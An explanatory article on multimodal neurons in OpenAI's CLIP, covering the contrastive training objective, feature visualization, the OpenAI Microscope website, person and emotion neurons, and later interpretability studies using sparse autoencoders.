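# Multimodal Neurons in CLIP and the OpenAI Microscope

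## CLIP, its neurons and the OpenAI Microscope

CLIP is an image-recognition model from OpenAI. Some of its units, called multimodal neurons, respond to one subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes such neurons for people, emotions and regions of the world, and reports that words written on an object can make the model misname it.

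The article was published on 4 March 2021 in Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. Its best-known example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man, which the article compares with cells in the human brain that respond to a particular celebrity. Readers could check much of this because OpenAI posted pictures of what each neuron responds to on a public website, OpenAI Microscope.

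### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length so that one can compare a picture with a sentence.

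Training proceeds batch by batch. Suppose a batch holds $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, one of which reads "Pepper the aussie pup". The image network produces vectors $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and the text network produces $T_1, \dots, T_N$. The dot product $I_i \cdot T_j$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how well picture $i$ fits caption $j$. All the scores together form an $N \times N$ grid with the true pairs on its diagonal, and training pushes the diagonal up and everything else down. For picture $i$ the penalty is

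$$-\ln \frac{e^{I_i \cdot T_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{I_i \cdot T_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number that training also adjusts. The fraction is the share of the row's total that goes to the correct caption, and as it approaches one the penalty approaches zero. A matching penalty runs down the columns, for each caption against all the pictures. This is what "contrastive" means in CLIP's full name, Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training.

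CLIP can then classify images with no further training. A user writes each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a dog" or "A photo of a plane", and runs the sentences through the text network. The image network computes a vector for a new picture, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence vector has the highest dot product with it. An ordinary classifier scores classes with a final layer of weights fitted to labelled examples. In CLIP, the text network generates these weights from the sentences, so researchers call the method zero-shot classification.

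A linear probe, the more conventional method, keeps the model fixed and uses labelled images to fit a weighted sum of its activations for each class. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, a linear classifier on top of CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, by almost 10%, but brought no average gain on seven other datasets meant to measure robustness. Goh and colleagues wanted probes mainly for inspection. Their probe was sparse, with a weight of zero for most neurons, so a person could list the few neurons behind each class.

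### What a neuron is here

The study concerns CLIP's image side, so a neuron that "responds to text" responds to a picture of text. OpenAI trained several CLIP models, and Goh and colleagues examined RN50x4 most closely. It is an enlarged version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Such a network is a stack of layers that each slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the output of the layer below. A channel is the output of one filter, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Researchers in this field conventionally count each channel as one neuron. The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons, and the neuron numbers in the study are channel indices in that layer.

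In the networks that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer and passes it through a ReLU, a function that replaces any negative number with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, has no natural unit, so the CLIP study often gives activations in standard deviations from zero. Its plots often show values from before the ReLU, because Nick Cammarata, a co-author, noticed that the images that push a neuron far below zero often share a theme too. The activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, so values of 30 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would almost never produce, do occur.

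Between these neurons and the single image vector stands one more step, attention pooling. At each position $i$ of the picture there is a list $x_i$ of 2,560 activations. The pooling layer compares every $x_i$ with the average over all positions and turns the comparisons into weights $A_i$ that add up to one. It then outputs

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i$$

with $W_o$ and $W_v$ standing for learned tables of weights. A component that works this way, choosing which parts of an image to read from and passing on what it finds there, is an attention head. CLIP's pooling layer runs several side by side. Other CLIP models, the vision transformers, use attention heads throughout the network in place of convolutions.

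If one ignores where things are in the picture, the whole path from neurons to score shrinks to a formula in which $x_{\text{img}}$ is the list of neuron activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ the text vector and $W$ a fixed table of weights:

$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T} \, W \, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\| \, \|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The product $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight per neuron. Any sentence therefore gives a linear probe that needs no fitting, and the weights show which neurons count for or against that sentence. Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", but much of what they say about how neurons combine depends on it.

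### Two ways of looking at a neuron

None of this says what a given neuron responds to. For that the study relied on two older techniques.

Feature visualization generates an image from noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Olah and colleagues argue that this is useful because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. The procedure can target a whole channel or the channel at a single position, and according to a course page from Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, the CLIP study did both.

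The trouble starts when a neuron responds to several kinds of image. A grocery-store detector fires for shop fronts and for aisles, and an optimizer that has to produce one picture tends to mash the two together or to draw one and drop the other. CLIP's neurons are an extreme case, since a photograph and a printed name have almost no pixels in common. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image toward a theme such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They collect pictures of the theme and train a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell them from ordinary pictures. Then they maximize

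$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ stands for the activations in a lower layer, $f$ for the rest of the path up to the neuron, and $w$ for the probe's weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each lower activation affects the neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The extra term therefore rewards features of the theme only to the extent that they also activate the neuron. The team still had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not determine why.

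Dataset examples are real images, rather than optimized ones, that activate a neuron most out of a large set run through the network. They show how the neuron behaves on actual pictures and may reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimizer missed. But they show only a correlation, so if all the top images show dogs on grass, the neuron might be detecting the grass.

Top dataset images and feature visualization work best together. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a neuron, 4e:55, whose top images include cat faces and the fronts of cars. These images alone don't rule out that the neuron responds to a shared feature, such as headlights that look like eyes. Feature visualization produced whiskers and furry legs along with shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated things. They call such neurons polysemantic.

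Both techniques cover only the top of a neuron's activation range. Most of the time a neuron fires weakly, and weak firing may mean something else. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues therefore divided the range from the strongest inhibition to the strongest activation into equal steps, sampled a fixed number of images for each step, and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. This was slow work, and filling the outermost steps meant checking millions of images. The resulting plots show what share of the images at a given activation level belong to a category, not how much of the category activates the neuron. If the neuron usually misses a rare subject, images of that subject would be lost among the many others near zero. For neurons not studied this way, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)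 gives a relevant caution that people have to interpret visualizations, that they easily overgeneralize, and that claims based on visualizations need further experiments.

### OpenAI Microscope

Both kinds of picture are tedious to make. OpenAI Microscope, which went online in April 2020, offered them ready-made. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a collection of visualizations of "every significant layer and neuron" in a handful of widely studied vision models. The main contributors were Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, with help from Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah. The images came from Lucid, an open-source feature visualization library that OpenAI helped maintain.

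The number of models the OpenAI Microscope covered at launch is unclear. OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in its first sentence and nine further down. InfoQ reported eight, VentureBeat reported nine, and The Next Web (2020) wrote eight and then quoted OpenAI's nine. None of these sources explains the difference. The collection included AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012; InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which won in 2014; ResNet v2; and a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes.

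The site's controls were modeled on those of a real microscope. According to InfoQ, a visitor chose a "location", the part of the network to examine, and a "technique", which served as the lens. A diagram of the network's layers linked to pages with hundreds of units each. The site showed feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of how units responded to families of synthetic images. It held millions of images, which VentureBeat reported were free to reuse under a Creative Commons license.

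OpenAI gave three reasons for building Microscope. The first in its announcement was speed. Anyone could already run Lucid, but looking at a neuron took minutes, and Microscope cut that to seconds. The team credited this speed with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had thought to look for. These neurons in InceptionV1 fire when one side of a patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth, and they seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

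Another reason was that every neuron got its own link. A researcher who wrote about a neuron could link to it, and a skeptical reader could open the page and check. The link also identified the exact network under discussion, which helped because, according to the announcement, there were five versions of InceptionV1. The last reason was to avoid repeated computation. Interpretability research needs little computing power by the standards of machine learning, but systematically visualizing a network can still take hundreds of GPU hours. With Microscope, OpenAI did this once so that other researchers didn't have to.

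### The car detector, and what pictures cannot settle

To show how the links could be used, OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who claims that InceptionV1 neuron 4c:447 is a car detector that combines a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. Each label gives a neuron's layer and channel. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) lists InceptionV1's nine main layers as mixed3a through mixed5b, so 4c:447 is channel 447 of mixed4c, and the other two neurons are in the previous layer, mixed4b.

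This is two claims. The first is about labels, which Microscope was good for testing. A reader could open the three pages and see whether the computed images and the real ones showed cars, wheels and windows. If the top images for 4b:373 had been clocks and dinner plates, the reader would have had reason within seconds to doubt the claim.

Pictures of neurons cannot show that the car detector is built from the wheel and window detectors, because they do not contain the weights that connect them. All three labels could be right and the car detector could still ignore the other two neurons. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the same Distill series, compares weights to the compiled instructions of a program and treats them as what one ultimately wants to understand. Here the weights do support the story, since Olah and colleagues report that 4c:447 detects wheels at the bottom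 of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. Their evidence came from a separate weight explorer, linked from the opening page of *Zoom In*. That page also links to another neuron from the earlier layer, 4b:491, which OpenAI's example leaves out, so "wheels plus windows" is probably a simplification. A companion article, a guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1, lets readers click on a neuron and see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer before and the layer after, partly as a guard against cherry-picking.

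Feature visualization shows that certain pixels make a neuron fire, but not that the wheel detector makes the car detector fire. Showing that requires changing the network and observing the effect, which a gallery of finished images does not allow. Olah and colleagues propose testing explanations this way, since someone who understands a group of connected neurons should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

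In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than building a better car detector. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. They explain that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell the signals apart because cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition limits what a neuron-by-neuron catalogue can show, since someone browsing that layer one unit at a time would find dog detectors that also respond to cars for no apparent reason.

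### The circuits project

Microscope developed alongside the circuits project, an open collaboration that Olah and colleagues ran through Distill. The project aimed to reverse-engineer vision networks by studying single neurons and the weights between them. Its opening article, *Zoom In*, appeared on 10 March 2020, a month before the Microscope website, and made three deliberately bold claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

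The clearest example of how much of this Microscope could support is the curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualizations show curves, the top dataset images contain curves, and artificial curves activate the neurons at the expected angles. Microscope offered material of all three kinds. The other arguments needed experiments or weights. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector stopped firing and its neighbor started. The weights leading into the detectors implemented a method for finding curves, and the neurons that read from the detectors were ones for which curves are useful, such as circle detectors. Finally, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

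Having several models in one place was useful for studying the claim that different networks learn similar features. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four architectures, though they called their evidence anecdotal. VentureBeat quoted the Microscope site, where OpenAI named the long-term comparative study of these models as the tool's main value.

### CLIP joins the collection

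In March 2021, alongside the Distill article, OpenAI added every neuron of CLIP RN50x4 to Microscope. Goh and Petrov had to move the site to a different technical base, which Goh and colleagues describe as difficult. As with InceptionV1, readers could now click a neuron in the article's diagrams to open its Microscope page. OpenAI's blog post also gave the numbers of the neurons it mentioned that seem to count (17, 202 and 310).

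Each CLIP neuron came with feature visualizations, dataset examples and text feature visualizations, which the older models could not have. The text visualizations probably came from a search that Goh and colleagues describe. It runs the scoring formula backwards by holding one image neuron fixed and altering a caption step by step, keeping changes that raise the score. The results resemble garbled social-media posts. For a neuron that responds to question marks, one begins "is always a question" and ends with a row of question-mark symbols.

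OpenAI also released the weights of RN50x4 and a second model, RN101. The weights were probably more important than the pictures, because they let anyone run new images through the network, alter a neuron and see how the scores changed, or check a connection. OpenAI published code for some of the article's diagrams too, in a small repository. According to Ecosyste.ms' *clip-featurevis* page, the repository had not changed since 21 March 2021 when the service last checked it in 2025.

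For language models, the nearest equivalent to Microscope in 2026 is Neuronpedia, a public site that began in 2023 as a reference work on neurons. Visitors can now search over 50 million "latents" and vectors, where a latent is typically a feature that a second network has extracted from a model's activations. Unlike Microscope, Neuronpedia also lets visitors strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's output changes. Together with OpenAI, Neuronpedia released a visualizer for a small model of Python code that shows which channels feed a neuron and which ones it writes to, with a warning that the work is not yet fully validated.

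Some people still build tools for exploring InceptionV1. Shin's *Feature Visualization* has an interactive playground with more than 1,500 of the model's units. Another independent rebuild shows a computed image for each neuron next to the ten ImageNet pictures that activate it most, along with a crop of the patch in each picture that activates the neuron.

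## Person neurons and what makes a neuron multimodal

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* uses the term "multimodal neuron" for a neuron in CLIP's vision side that responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of text. One example is neuron 244 of CLIP RN50x4, the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photos of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". The paper contrasts it with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

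Text here means words in a picture, since a caption typed into CLIP's text network never reaches neuron 244. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the match between the image and text networks could count as another kind of multimodality, perhaps like a human neuron that responds to hearing a word. They find it less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to produce that match.

They also suggest why an image network would develop such neurons. Text models generally learn features for topics, such as a country or a sport. To match captions with pictures, either CLIP's text network must lose those features or its image network must develop visual versions of them. The contrastive loss may not be essential, since the team found seemingly similar features in an earlier version trained to predict text.

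The phrase "the same subject" in the definition is imprecise. Neuron 244 also responds to photos of ordinary spiders, so a strict reader could say that the study's best-known example covers two subjects that share a name.

### Grandmother cells, concept cells and topics

Michael Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. Cammarata then compared it with neurons in the brain. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had described single neurons in epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. According to OpenAI, the most famous of these cells responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* adds that the cell responded even when she wore her Catwoman mask.

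Neuroscientists now call such a neuron a concept cell. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, give a strict test for one. They recorded 1,415 units (single neurons or small groups that an electrode cannot separate) in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and only 86 of the 314, roughly a quarter, also responded to the written name. The CLIP study has no matching figure because it counts the neurons a person can interpret, not those that respond to both pictures and names. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while patients were recalling an item, before its picture appeared, whereas a CLIP neuron can respond only to the current image.

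The grandmother cell is an older and more extreme idea. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientist Lettvin proposed in the 1960s that some cells respond to a picture of one familiar person, such as one's grandmother. Researchers dispute whether concept cells are grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich's history of the idea, quotes a report that Quian Quiroga does not think they are, at least in the original sense of the term. A commentary on Barwich's history replies that the two are the same, since both are multimodal and invariant, and that a cell whose firing has its own meaning cannot be just one part of a population code.

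Goh and colleagues think "grandmother neuron" is the wrong name for CLIP's neurons, because they also fire, more weakly, for associated things. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. Some human cells also respond to associated people. The cell for Jennifer Aniston responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and a cell for Oprah Winfrey responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. The team didn't find an Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they did find a *Friends* neuron that fires for her.

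The team also avoids the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into these units. They prefer to see a multimodal neuron as the visual version of a topic feature, one that activates for things that would be close together in a word embedding. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words with related uses get similar lists. Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP's image side can produce a word embedding. They drew words as images, ran them through the network and subtracted the average over many words. The nearest neighbors of "France" then included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Les", so the embedding reflects spelling and language as well as meaning.

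Neuron 244 fits the topic reading because spiders and Spider-Man belong to one topic. This reading also distinguishes neurons like 244 from polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that don't share a topic, though people still have to judge what counts as one topic.

### A survey of 50 neurons

To estimate how many neurons people can interpret, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They classed 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% as not yet interpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 64% to 88%, which is what 38 successes out of 50 would give. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for whether other people would have agreed with the researchers' classifications.

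To survey the layer more widely, the researchers looked at each neuron's feature visualizations, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as pictures. They then sorted selected neurons into families by hand. Besides people, emotions and regions, the families cover religions, brands, holidays, art styles, fictional universes, colors, times and counting. A yellow neuron fires for the color and for images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Some neurons are less abstract, such as one that detects the ending "-ing" in various fonts and sizes.

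Some of the computed images in the survey come from faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher picks a theme, such as faces, and uses a probe to steer the image toward it. A face in one of these images is therefore weaker evidence about the neuron than a face in an ordinary feature visualization. The team trained the face probe on two collections of face photographs, and the probes for architecture, interiors and nature on a dataset of scenes. A simpler objective, $f(g(x)) + w^{T}g(x)$, adds the face probe's score directly to the neuron's activation. It rewards any face, including one with no effect on the neuron, and the team found that it gave far worse images.

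Researchers outside OpenAI have tested single neurons under stricter conditions. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 answers from crowd workers about nine vision models, including a CLIP ResNet-50. Each worker saw some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers were right around 80% of the time for all the models when the examples were real photographs, and synthetic examples helped them less. None of the newer models scored higher than InceptionV1, and scores dropped sharply when the two new images produced less extreme activations.

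This is a useful check on the CLIP study's optimism, but it is indirect because Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and Goh and colleagues surveyed only the last. The test also overstates how well people understand a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for an ordinary ResNet-50 but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. People still chose correctly 60% of the time, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to, so part of an 80% score reflects elimination.

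### The Donald Trump neuron

Person neurons respond to more than faces. A Jesus Christ neuron detects crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. A Hitler neuron responds to his face, Nazi symbols and loosely related things such as German food. CLIP models differ in which people they have neurons for, apparently partly by chance. Whether a person has a neuron also seems to depend on how common they are in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model.

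"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines the Donald Trump neuron in the most detail. Cammarata collected about 650 images that activate it to different degrees and labeled them by hand without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who worked closely with him, activated it less. Musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced the most negative activations.

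The blinding has a limit. The labeler knew which neuron he was studying, and the team's hypothesis about that neuron informed the categories.

Only four images were in the category for Black and gay rights, so the team followed up by searching Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and taking the top ten results for each before looking at any activations. The activations for these images were roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols had the strongest effect. Rainbow flags and photos of King were consistently at −4 or lower, while a picture of several Black teenagers raising their fists was at −2.5.

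These negative values are measured before the ReLU, which turns them all into zero. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that the pooling layer in CLIP's ResNet models receives the neurons' activations only after this step. A rainbow flag at −4 and a chair at −0.1 therefore both contribute nothing through this neuron, and the flag cannot lower the score of a caption about Trump this way. A strong negative value could still matter in a mixed scene. For example, if a flag and Mike Pence appear in the same part of a picture, the flag's negative evidence may cancel Pence's weak positive evidence before the ReLU. So the follow-up shows an association in the weights that lead into the neuron, but not that the association affects CLIP's output.

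The 90% figure measures precision, not recall (the share of all Trump images that activate the neuron strongly). Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and the neuron fires strongly for 100 of these and for ten unrelated images. Trump images would make up 91% of those at the top of the plot. The other 900 Trump images would have activations near zero, where they would make up less than 0.1% of the images.

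A second experiment partly fills this gap by starting with named people. The team searched for "giving a speech at a microphone" with the names of eleven public figures, including Hillary Clinton, Nelson Mandela and Jeff Bezos, and plotted the neuron's median activation for each person. They report that the response follows an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump, and describe the neuron as a landscape in which Trump is the tallest peak. But they removed photos without a clear view of the face, so the experiment tests recall on easy cases.

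### Missing neurons and conjoined neurons

Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron helps to represent Pence. This is still consistent with thinking of neurons as topics, because Pence can be described as a mixture of topics.

OpenAI staff ran their own photos through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify pictures taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the city did not seem to break down into sensible parts such as "California" and "city". They believe the activations contain the information, either as a direction (a weighted mix of many neurons) or in some more complicated form. Someone who searched Microscope for a San Francisco neuron could therefore wrongly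 conclude that CLIP cannot recognize the city.

Other neurons have the opposite problem of responding to too many subjects. Goh and colleagues noticed that the subjects of these polysemantic neurons in CLIP are often suspiciously linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to "Christmas" and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The researchers call these neurons conjoined because their subjects overlap superficially in one form, here the spelling, and the neurons then also respond to unrelated photographs and drawings of those subjects.

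The team suggests that the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, or that the words may still be hard to distinguish in cases such as very large type. The overlap may also be an efficient way to fit many subjects into a limited number of neurons. The team did not rule out coincidence, since each subject has so many forms that some are bound to overlap. Testing this would require comparing the number of such overlaps with the number expected by chance, which the study did not do.

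Conjoined neurons do not fit the definition neatly. The Philadelphia neuron responds to both words and pictures, but these do not share a single subject. It also shows that a match between a photograph and a word does not prove that a neuron represents an idea, because the match may have originated in the word's spelling.

### Neurons or directions

These cases support the broader objection that the single neuron is the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that each neuron in CLIP's vision transformers corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. If concepts are directions that combine many neurons, a catalogue of single neurons will scatter each concept over many entries and mix several concepts in each entry.

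Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. For an activation vector $v$ it computes

$$\phi(v) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}\,\phi(v) + b$$

where $\phi(v)$ lists the features' strengths, $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ so that $\hat{v}$ comes close to $v$. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such networks on a large CLIP vision transformer, with about 20 features active per image.

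To compare features with the original neurons, the researchers scored how alike each unit's images are. They measured the similarity of every pair of images with a separate vision model and gave more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. The original neurons averaged 0.0135 in every layer tested. With an autoencoder no wider than the layer, about 90% of the features scored higher, and the best reached 0.86. People who compared the top images of two units agreed with the score 79% of the time. However, the reconstructed activations lost some accuracy, keeping only 64% to 79% of the original variance.

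The 0.0135 should not be applied to RN50x4, because Pach and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. No ReLU acts on the entries of this list one by one, so there is little reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single entry. RN50x4 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect concepts to correspond to single neurons.

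The score also behaves differently for residual stream entries than for activations after a ReLU. An entry in the residual stream has some positive or negative value for practically every image. The score rescales these values to run from zero to one, which leaves ordinary images somewhere in the middle, where they are so numerous that they outweigh the few that activate the unit most. The average score was 0.0135 in every layer, with almost no spread between neurons, which suggests that it mostly reflects the similarity of two random pictures. After a ReLU, images that don't activate the neuron stay at zero, and the rare ones that activate it strongly count for much more. A neuron like the Trump neuron would probably score well above 0.0135.

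Evidence suggests that polysemanticity is a smaller but real problem in convolutional networks. *PURE* (2024) looked for separate clusters among the images that activate each of the 2,048 neurons near the end of a ResNet-50. It found a few hundred neurons that were clearly more polysemantic than the rest, a share not far from the 18% in the CLIP survey. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed additional curve detectors that no single neuron showed.

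The closest relative of RN50x4 in this literature is RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution to the image vector with its single best direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Allowing four directions per neuron raised it to 70.0%. So a typical neuron in RN50x16 does roughly, but not exactly, one thing. Pach and colleagues' general conclusion that better units than neurons exist probably holds for RN50x4 too, though the gap is probably smaller than the huge one they measured.

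The features of a sparse autoencoder are not always clear to people either. Colin and colleagues showed participants the images that most activate a feature and asked them to click where it would fire in a new image. CLIP's features scored 79.7 on a scale where chance is 50, compared with 86 for an ordinary image classifier of the same size.

### Multimodal neurons in later models

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues used a single learned layer to connect an image network to a language model that had been trained only on text. They found neurons in the language model that turn visual information into related words. The meaning of "multimodal" then shifted, and from then on it usually referred to models that take in typed text alongside images.

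In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. For each neuron, they took the 50 image-and-text samples that activated it most and counted a sample as multimodal if the neuron responded strongly to several pieces of the image and several pieces of the text. One neuron responded to doughnuts in a photo and to the word for them in the photo's description. The rule does not require the image and the text to be about the same thing, but the researchers observed that they usually were.

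Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, do require it. They examined the first 5,000 features of a sparse autoencoder on a newer LLaVA model, had another model describe each feature's images and texts separately, and compared the descriptions. They counted 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be, ranging from 223 with a looser threshold to 23 with a stricter one.

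*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the features sparse autoencoders extract from models like CLIP tend to activate only for image inputs or only for text inputs. This does not necessarily contradict the CLIP study. A photograph of the written word "spider" is an image input, so a feature could respond to images alone and still be multimodal in the sense of Goh and colleagues.

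Researchers have since looked for multimodal neurons in audio models, using stronger causal tests than the plots for the Trump neuron could provide. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond distinctively both to recordings of, for example, an angry voice and to sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". They then shifted these neurons in a direction computed from text alone while the model processed other audio. In two of three models, this increased the tendency to give the intended answer significantly more than shifting random neurons did for 35 of 48 labels. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni, answered "happy" for every silent recording when shifted, up from 20% without the shift. In the third model, the shift worked for only 7 of 24 labels, possibly in part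 because that model also receives a written transcript of any speech.

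## Emotion and region neurons, how they combine, and the biases they carry

Captions often depend on how the people in a picture seem to feel. Goh and colleagues found dozens of CLIP neurons that each respond to a different emotion, whether it appears in a face, body language, a drawing or a written word. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and fires even when most of the face is covered. A few respond to the mood of a place; the creative neuron, for example, responds to art studios. Others are narrower, such as a neuron for silly expressions, which fires most for peace signs and the pout known as duckface.

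The team warns that emotion neurons respond to cues, which do not reveal a person's mental state. Facial expressions are unreliable evidence of what someone feels, and a poster with the word "lonely" on it is not evidence of how the person next to it feels.

This matters most for the neuron labeled "mental illness". It fires most strongly for images of words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly for drugs and for sad or stressed faces. Exercise, sports and music events produce its most negative activations. Its low and middle activations mostly represent ordinary negative emotions such as sadness, so the label fits only its highest activations. A moderate activation for someone's photo is, at most, evidence that the person is frowning.

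### How neurons add up to a class

The simplest example of combining neurons is a sparse linear probe that sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Goh and colleagues limited it to an average of about three neurons per class. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

A bird neuron counts toward bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, a string neuron toward violins and banjos, and an underwater neuron toward a group of water-related classes that a dictionary would not group together. The result roughly resembles WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet took its classes. The team suggests that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems, since CLIP was not given this one. But CLIP learned from captions containing words like "bird" and "dog", which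 may have supplied part of the hierarchy. The limit of three neurons also favors general neurons that many classes can share.

In zero-shot classification the weights come from a sentence. The approximate score from the first section can be written out neuron by neuron:

$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{\sum_n x_n w_n}{\|x_{\text{img}}\| \, \|x_{\text{text}}\|}, \qquad w = W x_{\text{text}}$$

A sentence such as "I feel bored" becomes 2,560 weights, one for each neuron's activation $x_n$. The norm of $x_{\text{img}}$ is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest for a given picture.

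The formula follows from the pooling layer if every position in the picture has the same activations $x$. The attention weights add up to one, so the weighted average is $x$ wherever the layer attends, and the output is $W_o W_v x$. Its dot product with the text vector has the form above, with $W = (W_o W_v)^T$. In real pictures, the activations differ between positions, and the pooling layer's heads attend to different positions.

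Bu and Gandelsman measured how much this matters in RN50x16. They split the image vector into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h z_{i,n}\Big) W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

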